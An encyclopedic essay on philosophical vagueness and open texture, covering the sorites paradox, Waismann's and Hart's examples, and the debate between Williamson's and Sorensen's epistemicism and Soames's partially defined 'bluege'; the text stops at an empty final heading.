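# Borderline and Unforeseen Cases: Epistemicism versus Semantic Indeterminacy

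## What makes a case borderline, and what makes one unforeseen

Vagueness is the feature of words such as "tall", "bald", "blue" and "heap" that makes it hard to say exactly where they stop applying. A man of 150 cm is not tall and a man of 200 cm is, but for some heights in between people hesitate or disagree, even when they know the man's height to the millimetre. A word that has never caused trouble can also become hard to apply when something turns up that nobody had in mind when they learned or taught it. Philosophers disagree about both sorts of case. Some think a question such as "Is he tall?" has a right answer even in the hard cases, though nobody can find it out, while others think it has no right answer in those cases.

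### The paradox of the heap

The best-known argument about vague words is the sorites paradox, which historians usually trace to the Greek philosopher Eubulides in the 4th century BC (*soros* is Greek for "heap"). One version has two premises and a conclusion:

1. One grain of sand is not a heap.
2. Whatever number n may be, if n grains are not a heap, adding one more grain does not produce a heap.
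3. Therefore ten thousand grains are not a heap.

Nobody disputes the first premise. The second rests on what the philosopher Crispin Wright called the tolerance of vague words: if a word applies to one thing, it applies to anything that differs from it only very slightly. The reasoning looks faultless too. With n = 1, it follows that two grains are not a heap. With n = 2, it follows that three are not, and after 9,999 such steps, that ten thousand are not. The argument also works in reverse. If ten thousand grains are a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, then a single grain is a heap.

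Sorites arguments can be built for words other than "heap". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives three conditions for building one. There must be a series of values ordered along the dimension that decides whether the word applies, such as height for "tall" or age for "old". Neighbouring values must differ only slightly or not noticeably. The word must be true of the first value and false of the last.

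The obvious way out is to reject the second premise, and an observation by the logician George Boolos seems to require this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* presents the observation with the word "child". If one more day never ends a childhood, then anyone who is a child at one day old is still a child at 36,500 days, or about a hundred years. A premise with that consequence is false. But in standard logic, calling it false means accepting that childhood has a last day, so that for some number n, a person is a child at n days old but not at n + 1. Most people find that unbelievable, and theories of vagueness differ largely over whether to accept it and in what sense.

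A vague predicate is a word like "heap" or "child", which has borderline cases and for which one tiny change never seems to make the difference. A borderline case of "heap" is a pile to which the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even for someone who has counted the grains and seen how they lie. The extension of "heap" is the set of all heaps, and one way to put the puzzle is to ask whether that set has an exact membership. Bivalence is the principle that every statement is either true or false, so "these 300 grains are a heap" must be one or the other. Excluded middle is the logical law that for any claim p, either p or not p, so either these 300 grains are a heap or they are not. The two principles are easy to confuse, but excluded middle yields a claim about the grains, while bivalence concerns the truth of statements. Some philosophers accept excluded middle and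 reject bivalence.

### Cases between two clear cases

More information clears up much everyday unclarity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness describes a boy whom people cannot classify as obese or not just by looking at him. His mother can calculate his body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres), and if the result is still unclear, she can consult a chart of weight for height. The boy is a borderline case only relative to the method of looking at him. He would be an absolute borderline case if no possible method of inquiry could settle the matter. Philosophers disagree about the absolute cases.

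The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described such cases in a 1902 dictionary entry. He wrote that a proposition is vague when there are possible situations about which it is intrinsically uncertain whether the speaker, had he contemplated them, would have counted them as excluded or allowed. Peirce attributed this uncertainty to the speaker's indeterminate habits of language, not to any ignorance in the interpreter. Someone who believes that childhood has a hidden last day can reject that explanation while agreeing that no inquiry will find the day.

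Borderline cases can be ordinary. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, mentions a man of 180 cm, receptacles somewhere between a vase and a bowl, and the question whether an elevator is a vehicle. Psychologists found in 1978 that people disagreed with each other about the elevator and that individuals also gave inconsistent answers. Everyone in such an experiment knows what an elevator is. The difficulty is partly that "vehicle" has no single scale like height. An elevator carries people, as a bus does, but it never leaves its shaft, and speakers have no fixed way to weigh these facts against each other. "Intelligent" is also vague in this way, because it leaves open which abilities count and how much. So "between two clear cases" has to cover a position on several familiar scales at once.

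### Open texture

Friedrich Waismann identified a different source of trouble in his 1945 paper *Verifiability*. He was arguing against the idea that a statement about a physical object can be translated without loss into statements about sense experience, so that the right experiences would verify it conclusively. Suppose someone says there is a cat next door, then goes in, sees it, strokes it and makes it purr. Later the creature grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Was it a cat with extraordinary properties, or does it belong to a new species? Waismann argued that no list of experiences drawn up beforehand would have covered this, because nobody had fixed what "cat" means for such an event.

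Waismann made the same point about gold, a word that seems to have an exact definition. Imagine a substance that looks like gold and passes every chemical test for gold, yet emits a new sort of radiation. People defined gold to distinguish it from other metals and from alloys, which was all they needed, and left the definition open in other respects. Waismann's German term for this was *Porosität der Begriffe*, the porosity of concepts. According to Ogleznev (2022), in *Friedrich Waismann’s Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, the logician William Kneale suggested the English term "open texture". J. L. Austin, at Oxford in the same period, gave the example of a goldfinch that explodes or quotes Virginia Woolf. Austin wrote that we would not know what to say if this happened, but we would not say we had been wrong to call it a goldfinch.

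Gold is a less secure example of open texture than the cat. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, report the common view that words for natural kinds are an exception to open texture, because speakers use "gold" for whatever shares the underlying nature of the familiar samples and leave it to science to discover that nature. On this view, the radiating metal has a correct classification that chemists could find. Shapiro and Roberts neither endorse nor reject the metaphysics behind this view, though they note that people also classify things for non-scientific purposes.

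Other examples come from history, so no one can dismiss them as fantasy. Adoption and stepmothers aside, it was once clear who a child's mother was, because the woman who produced the egg also carried the child and normally raised it. Reproductive technology separated these roles, and there was no rule for which of them made a woman the mother. Shapiro and Roberts say a community can then decide the new cases one way or the other, let the word take on more than one sense, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother".

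Even mathematics has had unforeseen cases, although Waismann thought that mathematical concepts were closed. Shapiro (2025), in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, recounts the history of Euler's claim that every polyhedron satisfies V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, which gives 2. Mathematicians later considered a solid shaped like a picture frame. With mitred corners, it has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. Some replied that the frame was not a real polyhedron, others that Euler was wrong. In Shapiro's view, nothing that earlier mathematicians had said or done settled which side was right about the word "polyhedron", and they had proved theorems about polyhedra since antiquity without needing to settle it.

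Waismann insisted that open texture is not vagueness: "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot." To remedy the vagueness of "tall", Shapiro and Roberts suggest agreeing to call a man tall just in case he measures at least 1.835 m. Such a rule is possible because everyone knows which heights are doubtful. Nobody could have written the corresponding rule for a picture frame before thinking of picture frames. Waismann also called open texture something like the possibility of vagueness. Ogleznev explains that this does not make it a kind of vagueness, just as the possibility of error is not a kind of error. A better definition of "vehicle" may remove the present doubts about the word and still not settle whether it applies to some future invention.

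Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, objects that Waismann does not properly separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. The cat passage supports this objection, because it raises both the question of whether anyone can be certain that there is a cat next door, which is about knowledge, and the question of what to call the creature once it has grown, which is about the word. Shapiro and Roberts deal with this by playing down the talk of certainty and keeping the claim about words. On their definition, a predicate has open texture if there could be an object such that neither the established use of the predicate nor any non-linguistic fact determines whether it applies.

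### Telling the two apart

Shapiro admits in his later paper that, on some views of vagueness, that definition fits the middle of a sorites series as well as it fits the giant cat. He adds only that cases of open texture typically "come out of the blue". In the earlier paper, he and Roberts call open texture "a kind of semantic indeterminacy" and see no need to decide whether it is a kind of vagueness or vagueness is a kind of open texture. They also decline to use "vague" for every kind of semantic indeterminacy, since that would beg the question against philosophers who deny that vagueness is indeterminacy at all. Open texture calls for the same caution, because anyone who says that a word has it, in their sense, is already committed to there being a possible case where the facts don't settle whether the word applies.

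Both sides can accept that an unforeseen case is one of a kind that nobody who shaped the use of the word had met or considered. This description concerns the word's history and leaves open whether the case has an answer. Many unforeseen cases are clear. The people who first spoke of vehicles had carts in mind, but an electric car is clearly a vehicle. Other unforeseen cases are unclear, and these are also borderline under the broad definition given earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness says that we should expect absolute borderline cases among unfamiliar ones, because people do not develop criteria where they see no need for a decision. Its example is whether a two-headed man who loses one head has been decapitated. Past usage fits "remove a head" and "make headless" equally well, because until now anyone who did one also did the other.

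The two cases are unclear for different reasons. The man of 180 cm is hard to classify because he falls between clear cases on a scale everyone knows, and a little more or less height would move him towards one side. The radiating gold is hard to classify because it differs from ordinary gold in a respect that nobody had considered. No series of slightly different cases connects it to a clear case on either side, and deciding how to treat radiation would not help with the next unforeseen case.

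Some cases are both borderline and unforeseen. Waismann imagined a being that looks, speaks and behaves like a man but is only one span tall, about 23 cm. We can picture a line of beings from ordinary height down to this one, each a millimetre shorter than the last, and no single millimetre seems to matter. The case is also unforeseen because nobody who shaped the word "man" had to ask whether size could disqualify anyone. A more ordinary example involves the rule "no vehicles in the park", which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed in 1958. A motor car is plainly a vehicle, but Hart asked about bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. A hoverboard falls somewhere between roller skates and a motorcycle in weight and speed, and it would also have been a new kind of thing in 1958.

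Zeifert (2020), in *Rethinking Hart*, compares Hart with Waismann and concludes that their examples differ only in degree. He argues that any line between predictable and unforeseeable cases is arbitrary, because foreseeability is vague and subjective and Waismann never said how strange a case must be. He is right that the line is arbitrary, but the difference can still matter, just as the difference between one grain and ten thousand matters even though any line between a grain and a heap is arbitrary.

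Designers of AI systems face both kinds of case, because a system learns a concept in one setting and has to apply it in another. A program that sorts pictures of plants gives each picture a score for every class it knows. Égré points out that the label can be in doubt either because two classes get nearly equal scores or because even the best class scores so low that the plant seems to belong to none of them. He identifies the low score with open texture. Old concepts can also fail when applied to new situations. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) imagine a police AI that has learned the old definition of death as the stopping of the heart and therefore arrests heart transplant surgeons. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, in *Generalised models*, called this kind of breakdown model splintering.

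Philosophers have proposed five main accounts of borderline cases. Epistemicists hold that vague words have sharp boundaries whose location nobody can know, so a statement about a borderline case is true or false like any other. Supervaluationists hold that a statement is true if it is true on every admissible way of making its vague words precise, and that statements about borderline cases are often neither true nor false. Degree theorists think that truth comes in degrees from 0 to 1, with borderline statements somewhere in the middle. Contextualists think that what a vague word applies to shifts with the context, which may include the judgements speakers have just made. A few philosophers accept the reasoning of the sorites paradox and conclude that vague words are incoherent or apply to nothing.

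## The epistemic view: sharp boundaries nobody can know

According to epistemicists, a heap has an exact minimum number of grains and childhood has a last day, but nobody can find out which number or which day. The best-known defenders of epistemicism are Roy Sorensen, in *Blindspots* (1988) and *Vagueness and Contradiction* (2001), and Timothy Williamson, in *Vagueness* (1994). Both keep classical logic and bivalence, but they argue for sharp boundaries in different ways and disagree about why nobody can find them.

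Suppose some designers invent the colour word "bluege" for a row of paint shades that runs gradually from blue to beige. They stipulate that the shades at the blue end are bluege and that those at the beige end are not, but they say nothing about nine shades in between, numbered 1 to 9 from the blue end. An epistemicist holds that shade 5 either is bluege or is not, even though it is natural to say that the designers left it undecided. On this view, there is a last bluege shade somewhere in the row, and the next shade is not bluege. The last bluege shade could be any of the nine, or the final one that the designers stipulated to be bluege, so the boundary has ten possible places.

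Epistemicism gives a short answer to the sorites paradox. Domosławski (2022), in *Shifty Semantics and Slippery Slopes*, replaces the general premise of the heap argument with a separate premise for each added grain. For an epistemicist, one of these premises is false. Wright (1994), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, attacks the view at length but grants that it offers "the simplest possible dissolution of the sorites paradox". He also credits epistemicists with a useful reminder that what we observe is people hesitating and disagreeing about borderline cases, and that it takes a theory to conclude that there is no fact for them to know. The usual reaction to epistemicism is still disbelief, although MacFarlane (2019), in *How to Resist Epistemicism*, points out that its non-classical rivals have unknowable boundaries too.

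### Williamson's argument for bivalence

Williamson starts from two principles about truth and falsity. Dorr (2005), in *Williamson on Epistemicism*, states them as follows, where u is an utterance and P stands for any sentence:

(T) If u says that P, then u is true if and only if P.

(F) If u says that P, then u is false if and only if not P.

Bivalence is the claim that if u says that P, then u is either true or false. Now let u be somebody's utterance of "Shade 5 is bluege", and suppose a philosopher denies bivalence for it:

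1. u is not true, and u is not false. (This is the denial.)
2. u is true if and only if shade 5 is bluege. (From T.)
3. So shade 5 is not bluege. (From 1 and 2.)
4. u is false if and only if shade 5 is not bluege. (From F.)
5. So it is not the case that shade 5 is not bluege. (From 1 and 4.)
6. Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other.

So the philosopher cannot consistently deny bivalence for any utterance that says something. In classical logic it follows that u is true or false. Someone who doubts classical logic could still decline to assert or deny bivalence. Williamson replies that classical logic is far simpler and more powerful than its rivals and has a much better record, and that we should not give it up over a problem like this one.

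Philosophers who believe in truth-value gaps, statements that are neither true nor false, must reject one of the steps. Robert Williams, in *Indeterminate Oughts*, discusses a close variant of the argument and notes that they reject the principle linking truth to the facts, the counterpart of (T). Wright describes a milder option, which is to accept "u is true if and only if shade 5 is bluege" only in the weak sense that whenever either side is true, the other is true as well. If "shade 5 is bluege" has no truth value, then "u is true" is false, so the two sides differ in status. Nobody can then infer from u's not being true that shade 5 is not bluege, and line 3 fails. This option requires "it is true that shade 5 is bluege" and "shade 5 is bluege" to express different thoughts, though they hardly seem to.

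Wright himself thinks truth-value gaps are a mistake. Competent people may permissibly disagree about whether a reddish-orange patch is red. But if the patch had a third status that ruled out both its being red and its not being red, both parties would be wrong. He prefers to say that the matter has been left open, which is compatible with either answer. He can then avoid line 1 and claim only that the patch is neither definitely red nor definitely not red.

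Williamson asks what it could take for a man to be definitely thin beyond his being thin. Wright's first attempt at an answer is that a patch is definitely red if anyone who looked at it and judged that it was not red must have gone wrong in some ordinary way, such as through poor light, bad eyesight or misunderstanding the word. Two people can disagree about a borderline patch without either having gone wrong in any such way. An epistemicist can accept all of this and add that one of the two is still right. The dispute is then over whether there is any reason to add it.

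Wright also finds the argument suspiciously strong because it leaves no room for indeterminacy even where speakers intended it, as the designers did when they said nothing about the nine shades. Teller, in *Williamson’s Epistemicism and Properties Accounts of Predicates*, rejects both of Williamson's positive arguments for bivalence. He thinks epistemicism follows directly from Williamson's assumption that predicates stand for properties, and he takes the failure of epistemicism to count against that assumption.

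However, giving up bivalence may not be enough to escape the conclusion. Dorr points out that the ignorance follows from excluded middle alone, without mentioning truth or utterances. Either shade 5 is bluege or it is not. We do not know that it is, and we do not know that it is not. So either it is bluege and we do not know that it is, or it is not bluege and we do not know that it is not. Anyone who rejects bivalence but keeps excluded middle still has to explain what is wrong with this reasoning.

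### Sorensen's arguments for sharp boundaries

Sorensen argues that the alternative to sharp boundaries is incoherent. Someone who rejects them, he thinks, has to say that some difference in height is too small ever to matter to whether a man is short. He replies with a sorites argument about sorites arguments. It starts with a sorites argument for "short man" that goes up by 10,000 millimetres (ten metres) at each step. The second premise of that argument is plainly false, since a man ten metres taller than a short man is not short. But if the premise is false for steps of n millimetres, it seems it must also be false for steps of n − 1 millimetres. Repeating this reasoning leads to steps of one millimetre, so somewhere a single millimetre makes the difference between short and not short. Anyone who resists has to name, or at least believe in, an exact smallest step that makes the premise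 false, and that is another hidden boundary.

Wright answers that Sorensen's argument refutes only people who think tiny differences never matter. Supervaluationists and degree theorists deny that premise and also deny that there is a sharp boundary. They may be wrong to think they can do both, but Sorensen assumes that they cannot.

Sorensen's other argument concerns two clones who start out short and grow at exactly the same rate, one beginning a moment before the other. A process that starts earlier and runs at the same speed should finish earlier. So there must be a time when the first clone has become tall and the second has not, and by shortening the head start we can make the difference in their heights as small as we like. Wright replies that the principle about processes holds only if the end of the process is at least as precise as its beginning. The beginning is exact here, because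 a clone starts growing as soon as he is taller than he was, but "has become tall" is vague. A head start of one second is too short for one clone to be definitely tall while the other is definitely not.

Bivalence also leaves open how the true cases are arranged. Watson (2026), in *Vagueness: Two Myths*, proposes an epistemicism without sharp borderlines, in which the things a vague word applies to are scattered at random through the grey zone. Every statement would still be true or false, but a man could fail to be tall even though someone shorter is tall. Wright takes it as obvious that this cannot happen. In a finite row such as the paint shades, at least one bluege shade would still have a neighbour that is not bluege.

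### Why nobody could find the boundary

Even if the boundary exists, an epistemicist has to explain why we cannot find it. Sorensen once suggested that no explanation was necessary. He later proposed that a true statement about a borderline case has no truthmaker, meaning that nothing in the world makes it true. We know ordinary facts because we are causally connected to whatever makes them true, as when we see the cat next door. If nothing makes it true that shade 4 is bluege, we have nothing to be connected to and so cannot know that it is.

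Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, objects that this could work only for contingent truths (those that might have been false), a limit Mark Jago has argued for. Moral truths are plausibly necessary, and so, it seems, is the truth about how many grains a heap needs.

Williamson's explanation is more elaborate and has received far more attention. It begins with the idea that knowledge needs a margin for error. In Wright's example, someone judges by eye which canes in a row are less than six feet (183 cm) long. The canes range from under 168 cm to over 198 cm, each about 1.6 mm longer than the last. When shown the longest cane that is under six feet, she may correctly believe that it is under six feet, but she would have believed the same of the next cane, which is not. She was right by luck, so she did not know. She can know that a cane is under six feet only if it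 falls short by a comfortable margin. Dorr states the general principle that if someone knows that P, then P holds in every situation sufficiently like the actual one in the relevant respects.

This principle cannot explain why we are ignorant about heaps. Suppose 100 grains are in fact enough to make a heap. Unlike the length of a cane, the number of grains a heap needs does not vary from one situation to another, so 100 grains are enough in every possible situation. The principle therefore does not prevent us from knowing that 100 grains are enough. Even a wild guess that they are would satisfy it. Williamson gives an example from arithmetic in *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*. The number 17 is a borderline case of a small number, but if it is small, it is necessarily small.

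Williamson therefore amends the principle to apply to judgements. On Dorr's formulation, if someone knows that P by making a particular judgement, she would also judge something true in every sufficiently similar situation in which she made that judgement. A judgement made in the same words can have a different content in another situation, because the words can mean something different there. Williamson distinguishes two ways in which "Jack is bald" might have been false. Jack might have had more hair. Or his scalp might have been exactly the same, but people might have used "bald" slightly differently, so that it stood for a slightly more demanding condition, which Williamson writes as "bald*". Williamson holds that in ordinary borderline cases, the danger of this second kind of error is what prevents knowledge.

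The danger is real only if meanings shift easily. John Hawthorne called the idea that they do semantic plasticity. What "bald" applies to depends on how a whole community uses the word, and that use could easily have been a little different. If a few more people had called a certain man bald, for example, the boundary would have moved slightly and nobody would have noticed.

Suppose someone correctly judges that to be bald is to have fewer than 3,832 hairs on one's scalp. Had people used "bald" very slightly differently, it would have meant having fewer than 3,831 hairs, and her judgement, made in the same words, would have been false. So her judgement is not knowledge, even though it is true. She also could not easily work out the boundary from the evidence. *Locating Vagueness* attributes to Williamson the claim that we can never know all the details of a word's use, or exactly how that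 use determines what the word applies to.

The same account explains why we know so much about clear cases. Ten thousand grains piled up would still be a heap under any small change in how we use "heap". There is also some reason, apart from vagueness, to accept that a judgement is not knowledge if the same way of judging could easily have led to a false one. Someone who irrationally settles on a mathematical claim that happens to be true does not know it, even though the claim could not have been false. Williamson says this is because he could as easily have settled, in the same way, on a different claim that was false.

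### Objections to the explanation

Magidor and Kearns (2008), in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, observe that this explanation lets Williamson say both why nobody can locate the boundary and how vagueness differs from other ignorance, such as not knowing how many hairs a stranger has. Without it, an epistemicist can insist that the boundaries exist but can say little about what makes a word vague.

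Wright complains that margins for error explain too little. They may show why we cannot know that the boundary lies between shades 4 and 5, if that is where it lies. But we also cannot know that it does not lie between shades 6 and 7, and Wright thinks margins for error leave this further ignorance unexplained. The amended principle seems to explain much of it. If a small change in use would have put the boundary between 6 and 7, a belief that it does not lie there could easily have been false. This explanation works only if the boundary could easily have moved that far. An epistemicist therefore needs the shifts in meaning that could easily have happened to cover the whole borderline region, and it is hard to see how anyone would check that they do.

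Wright also notes that we cannot even imagine having a good reason to place the boundary at one shade rather than its neighbour. Justified beliefs can be false, so an explanation based on what knowledge requires does not obviously explain why we also lack justified beliefs about where the boundary is.

The example of the canes raises a more serious objection. The woman who judges by eye cannot tell which is the last cane under six feet, but she can measure them. Wright concludes that Williamson has shown only that we cannot find a vague word's boundary by the methods we normally use to apply the word. To rule out every method, Williamson would have to explain why we cannot find out which precise property "bald" stands for.

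Williamson's claim that we are ignorant of the details of use, and of how use fixes meaning, is a partial answer, but it makes the obstacle look practical, since a being who knew every fact about use and every principle of meaning might overcome it. Yli-Vakkuri (2016), in *Epistemicism and modality*, accordingly describes vagueness as an obstacle to knowledge for us and for creatures relevantly like us. This is weaker than claiming that nobody could ever know, but it may be all that epistemicism needs.

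Wright also raises a worry about deliberate vagueness. If I ask you to stand roughly here, an epistemicist must say that my intention already has exact limits that I cannot know. One might reply that people often intend things they do not fully understand, as when someone intends to drink water without knowing what water is. Wright answers that people who use the word "water" mean to leave its nature for science to discover, but nobody who says "roughly here" expects investigators to find its limits. He adds that epistemicists cannot even sketch how our use of words would give them such exact reference.

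Ray (2004), in *Williamson's master argument on vagueness*, goes further and concludes that the argument is not suited to explaining our ignorance at all. He also argues, in three ways, that it defeats itself, because the principles behind it can be used to argue against one of its premises.

Magidor and Kearns are friendlier critics, since they assume for most of their paper that Williamson is right about sharp cut-off points. They reject his explanation of why nobody can know where those points are, because it depends on a principle they call meta-linguistic belief safety. Roughly, the principle is that a belief is knowledge only if the sentence expressing it could not easily have expressed a falsehood. It is not obvious that knowledge requires this. Suppose Ann lives on Elm Street and doesn't know that the town council decided, by a single vote, against giving that name to a different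 street. Her sentence "I live on Elm Street" could easily have expressed a falsehood, yet it seems that she knows she lives on Elm Street.

Magidor and Kearns explain the ignorance differently, by appeal to arbitrary reference. A mathematician who begins a proof with "let n be an arbitrary whole number" can be taken to refer to one particular number. Nobody can know which, because nothing about the mathematician's use of "n" singles it out. In the same way, "bald" would stand for one of the many precise properties that fit our use of the word, and nothing further would explain why it is that one. This account does not need boundaries to shift with small changes in use. It also answers Wright's point about the tape measure, because even complete knowledge of use would not reveal the boundary. But it requires facts about meaning that use does not settle, and many philosophers will find these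 harder to believe in than the sharp boundaries themselves.

A technical objection from Yli-Vakkuri led Williamson to refine his position. Let D be a complete and precise description of how people actually use "bald", and suppose that Jack is a borderline case who is in fact bald. The sentence "If people use 'bald' in way D, then Jack is bald" is then true, and it is just as borderline as "Jack is bald". But no small change in use would make it express a falsehood. If people used the word in way D, it would mean what it actually means, and Jack would be bald. If they used it differently, the if-clause would be false, and logicians count a conditional of this simple kind as true whenever its if-clause is false.

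Williamson concedes that this refutes the simplest statement of his view, on which every true borderline sentence would have been false after some slight change of meaning. He replies that if words had been used slightly differently, a person who thinks this way would have believed a different conditional, containing an accurate description of that use, and that conditional could have been false. The belief in the actual conditional is therefore unsafe in the same way as the irrational belief in a mathematical truth. He allows that creatures hard-wired to believe the actual conditional, but no similar ones, might know what we cannot. The reply is consistent, but the explanation now depends on which beliefs count as similar, as well as on slight changes of meaning.

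### Moral words

A different objection starts from words whose meaning does not seem to shift when their use does. In Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons's thought experiment Moral Twin Earth, a property to do with the consequences of actions governs how people on Earth use "permissible". On Twin Earth, accordance with Kant's categorical imperative governs how people use it. On both planets people use the word to praise and blame each other and to decide what to do. A visitor from Earth would think that the people of Twin Earth had different moral opinions, not that they meant something else by "permissible". If she is right, the word refers to the same thing on both planets despite a large difference in use.

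This is awkward for Williamson because "permissible" is vague. In Schoenfield's example, Darryl is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. It is permissible for him to look away for one second but not for five minutes, and somewhere around 30 seconds it becomes unclear. If a small change in use would not alter what "permissible" refers to, then such a change could not make a true belief about the limit false, and we need another explanation of why we cannot know where the limit is.

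The obvious reply is that a word's meaning can survive large changes in use and still be sensitive to small ones. Williams compares this to a stone lying loosely in a hollow, which can move by millimetres but not by metres. He does not think the reply succeeds, because if two communities differed only over borderline cases of permissibility, we would still say they disagreed about what is permissible.

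Schoenfield has another argument against letting the reference of "permissible" follow small changes in use. Cheryl and her partner are agonising over whether an abortion at 150 days would be permissible when an anthropologist arrives with detailed surveys of how their community uses the word. If its reference depended so closely on use, the couple could settle their question by spending the night analysing the data. That would be a sensible way to settle a borderline case of "bald", but it seems the wrong way to settle a moral question.

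Schoenfield's argument applies to people who accept robust moral realism, the view that moral truths are necessary and do not depend on how anyone thinks or speaks. Someone with a different view of morality could more readily allow the reference of "permissible" to shift. The argument is also compatible with bivalence, since "permissible" might have a sharp boundary that we cannot find for some other reason.

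But the two alternatives, arbitrary reference and Sorensen's missing truthmakers, do not obviously help. Williams, citing Schoenfield, says that both have the same trouble with stable moral words. If reference is arbitrary and use does not settle what "permissible" refers to, two communities that used the word identically might still be talking about different things. And an epistemicist who gives moral words a separate explanation can no longer hold, as Williamson does, that a word's vagueness consists in how its meaning differs from others that speakers could not tell apart from it.

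Philosophers still disagree about how serious this problem is. Hawthorne (2022), in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, argues that several recent objections to an epistemic account of moral vagueness fail. Domosławski tries to save the account by tying the reference of moral words to how speakers respond to reasons. Schoenfield concludes instead that, if robust moral realism is true, moral vagueness is in the world and would remain even for beings who knew everything and spoke a perfect language. Williams also sees more promise in treating this indeterminacy as a basic feature of the world, because people could then be uncertain about borderline cases in the ordinary way while "permissible" kept a stable reference.

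## Whether past use of a word can settle a case no speaker met

If "bald" or "bluege" has a sharp boundary, something must have put it there, most obviously the way people use the word. Most philosophers of language accept that meaning depends on use in at least a weak sense. Gasparri (2021), in *Semantic Supervenience*, states the general principle that two possible worlds exactly alike in every respect other than meaning must also be alike in meaning. So if two communities do and say exactly the same things in the same surroundings, their words mean the same. Philosophers call this kind of dependence supervenience. Kearns and Magidor, who also object to Williamson's account of ignorance, are among the few who deny it.

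Epistemicists who rely on use need the stronger claim, as Domosławski describes it, that one boundary fits the pattern of use better than any other. The weak claim does not imply this. If two islands have identical histories of using "bluege" and the boundary on one comes after shade 4, the weak claim implies that it comes after shade 4 on the other too. But the weak claim is also true if the word has no boundary on either island and leaves all nine shades unsettled. Adding bivalence guarantees a boundary, and the same one on both islands, but doesn't explain why it comes after shade 4 rather than shade 5.

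Vann McGee and Brian McLaughlin press this point against Williamson, who has suggested that meaning may depend on use in an "unsurveyably chaotic" way, so that nobody could trace how the boundary comes about. In *Temporal Externalism and Epistemic Theories of Vagueness*, Jackman (2004) replies that this makes sharp boundaries possible but gives us no reason to believe in them. He asks how our use of "bald" could make a man with 342 hairs bald if their average length is 5.0001 mm but not if it is 5.0002 mm. However, Domosławski notes that supervaluationists also rely on a general assumption about use. They assume that several boundaries fit the use of a vague word equally well, but nobody has a complete theory of how use fixes meaning that would prove this.

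Whether past use can settle an unforeseen case depends on what counts as use. Jackman, in *Temporal Externalism, Normativity and Use*, distinguishes the claim that current use fixes what a word applies to from the claim that past and current use do so together. He counts as use what the whole community has said, what it is disposed to say, and the surroundings in which its members speak. Dispositions matter a great deal for a case that nobody has met. No coachman in 1800 ever called an electric car a vehicle, but he surely would have done so after watching one carry passengers down a road. Past use can therefore settle many unforeseen cases. The dispute is over cases where the dispositions are missing or conflict.

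### The islanders and the missing shades

Scott Soames invented the word "bluege" to show that a word can be meaningful and still leave cases open. In Soames, in *The Possibility of Partial Definition*, the word belongs to a small community on a desert island whose members share no language and set out to create one. They stipulate that the blue shades they find on the island are bluege and that the greens and other colours are not. (Soames's row of shades therefore runs from blue to green, not to beige, but this makes no difference to the argument.) Some shades between blue and green do not exist on the island, so nobody notices that the stipulations leave them out. Two rules govern the word:

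- If a thing has one of the island's blue shades, "bluege" applies to it.
- If a thing has one of the island's other shades, "bluege" does not apply to it.

Soames calls a word like this partially defined. Its rules give one condition that is enough for the word to apply and another that is enough for it not to apply, but some things meet neither condition. There are nine missing shades, with shade 1 the bluest and shade 5 exactly in the middle. Suppose a visitor brings a piece of cloth in shade 5. Soames argues as follows:

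1. The islanders' stipulations say nothing about shade 5.
2. Shade 5 is as similar to the nearest shade that they stipulated to be bluege as it is to the nearest one that they stipulated not to be.
3. So the case for saying that "bluege" applies to the cloth is no better than the case for saying that it does not.
4. So the facts determine neither answer, and complete knowledge of them would not justify either.

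The question is whether the word already applies to the cloth, not how the islanders should extend it. Soames adds that if someone who knew all the relevant facts could not know that the cloth is bluege, nobody who knew less could know it either. Learning more can make someone lose knowledge, as when a misleading report makes her doubt something she knew, but Soames says that learning still more restores it.

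An epistemicist will object to the step from line 3, which is about reasons a person could weigh, to line 4, which is about what the facts determine, because on Williamson's view the facts may determine an answer in a way nobody can follow. The phrase "all the relevant facts" is also somewhat unclear. If it is a fact that shade 5 is bluege, someone who knew every fact would know that too. Soames must mean the facts about the shades and what the islanders said and did, and he must assume that if these facts fixed an answer, someone who knew them all could work it out.

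That assumption is plausible for the islanders, since two stipulations make up the whole history of their word. It is less plausible for "blue", whose long, untidy history is unlikely to have produced an exact tie. So the example supports the claim that a word could have a gap better than the claim that ordinary vague words do. Soames says he has not argued for gaps in English. His example bears on both borderline and unforeseen cases, because the missing shades are unforeseen and lie between clear cases. But the tie in line 2 requires a scale, and many unforeseen cases, such as Waismann's radiating gold, do not lie on one.

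Soames also avoids Williamson's argument for bivalence. He rejects both "Shade 5 is bluege" and "Shade 5 is not bluege", but he does not say that the first sentence is untrue, so he never makes the denial that the argument starts with.

This requires Soames to give up excluded middle in some cases. Suppose two pots of paint, A and B, are both in shade 5. The islanders' rules don't settle either half of the sentence "Pot A is bluege or pot B is not bluege", and it is hard to see how they could make the whole sentence true. But the pots are exactly the same colour, so this sentence should have the same status as "Pot A is bluege or pot A is not bluege". Soames concludes that we should accept neither these sentences nor their negations. His argument assumes that the status of an "or" sentence depends entirely on the status of its two halves, which supervaluationists deny.

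Williamson also objects that if a sharp line between the blue things and the rest is arbitrary, one between the blue things and the undefined ones seems just as arbitrary. The islanders drew that second line by stipulation, but English speakers never did. In *Reply to Anil Gupta, Matthew McGrath, Jamie Tappenden and Timothy Williamson*, Soames (2002) suggests that the predicate "looks green" clearly applies to whatever every competent speaker with normal eyesight would judge to look green in good conditions. Anyone who denied that such a thing looks green would give evidence of not understanding the words. Use could fix a boundary around the things everyone agrees on, but nothing comparable fixes one among the things people dispute. Soames concedes that notions such as "competent speaker" may themselves be vague, and he calls this the most serious unsolved problem for his theory.

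### Falsehood as the default

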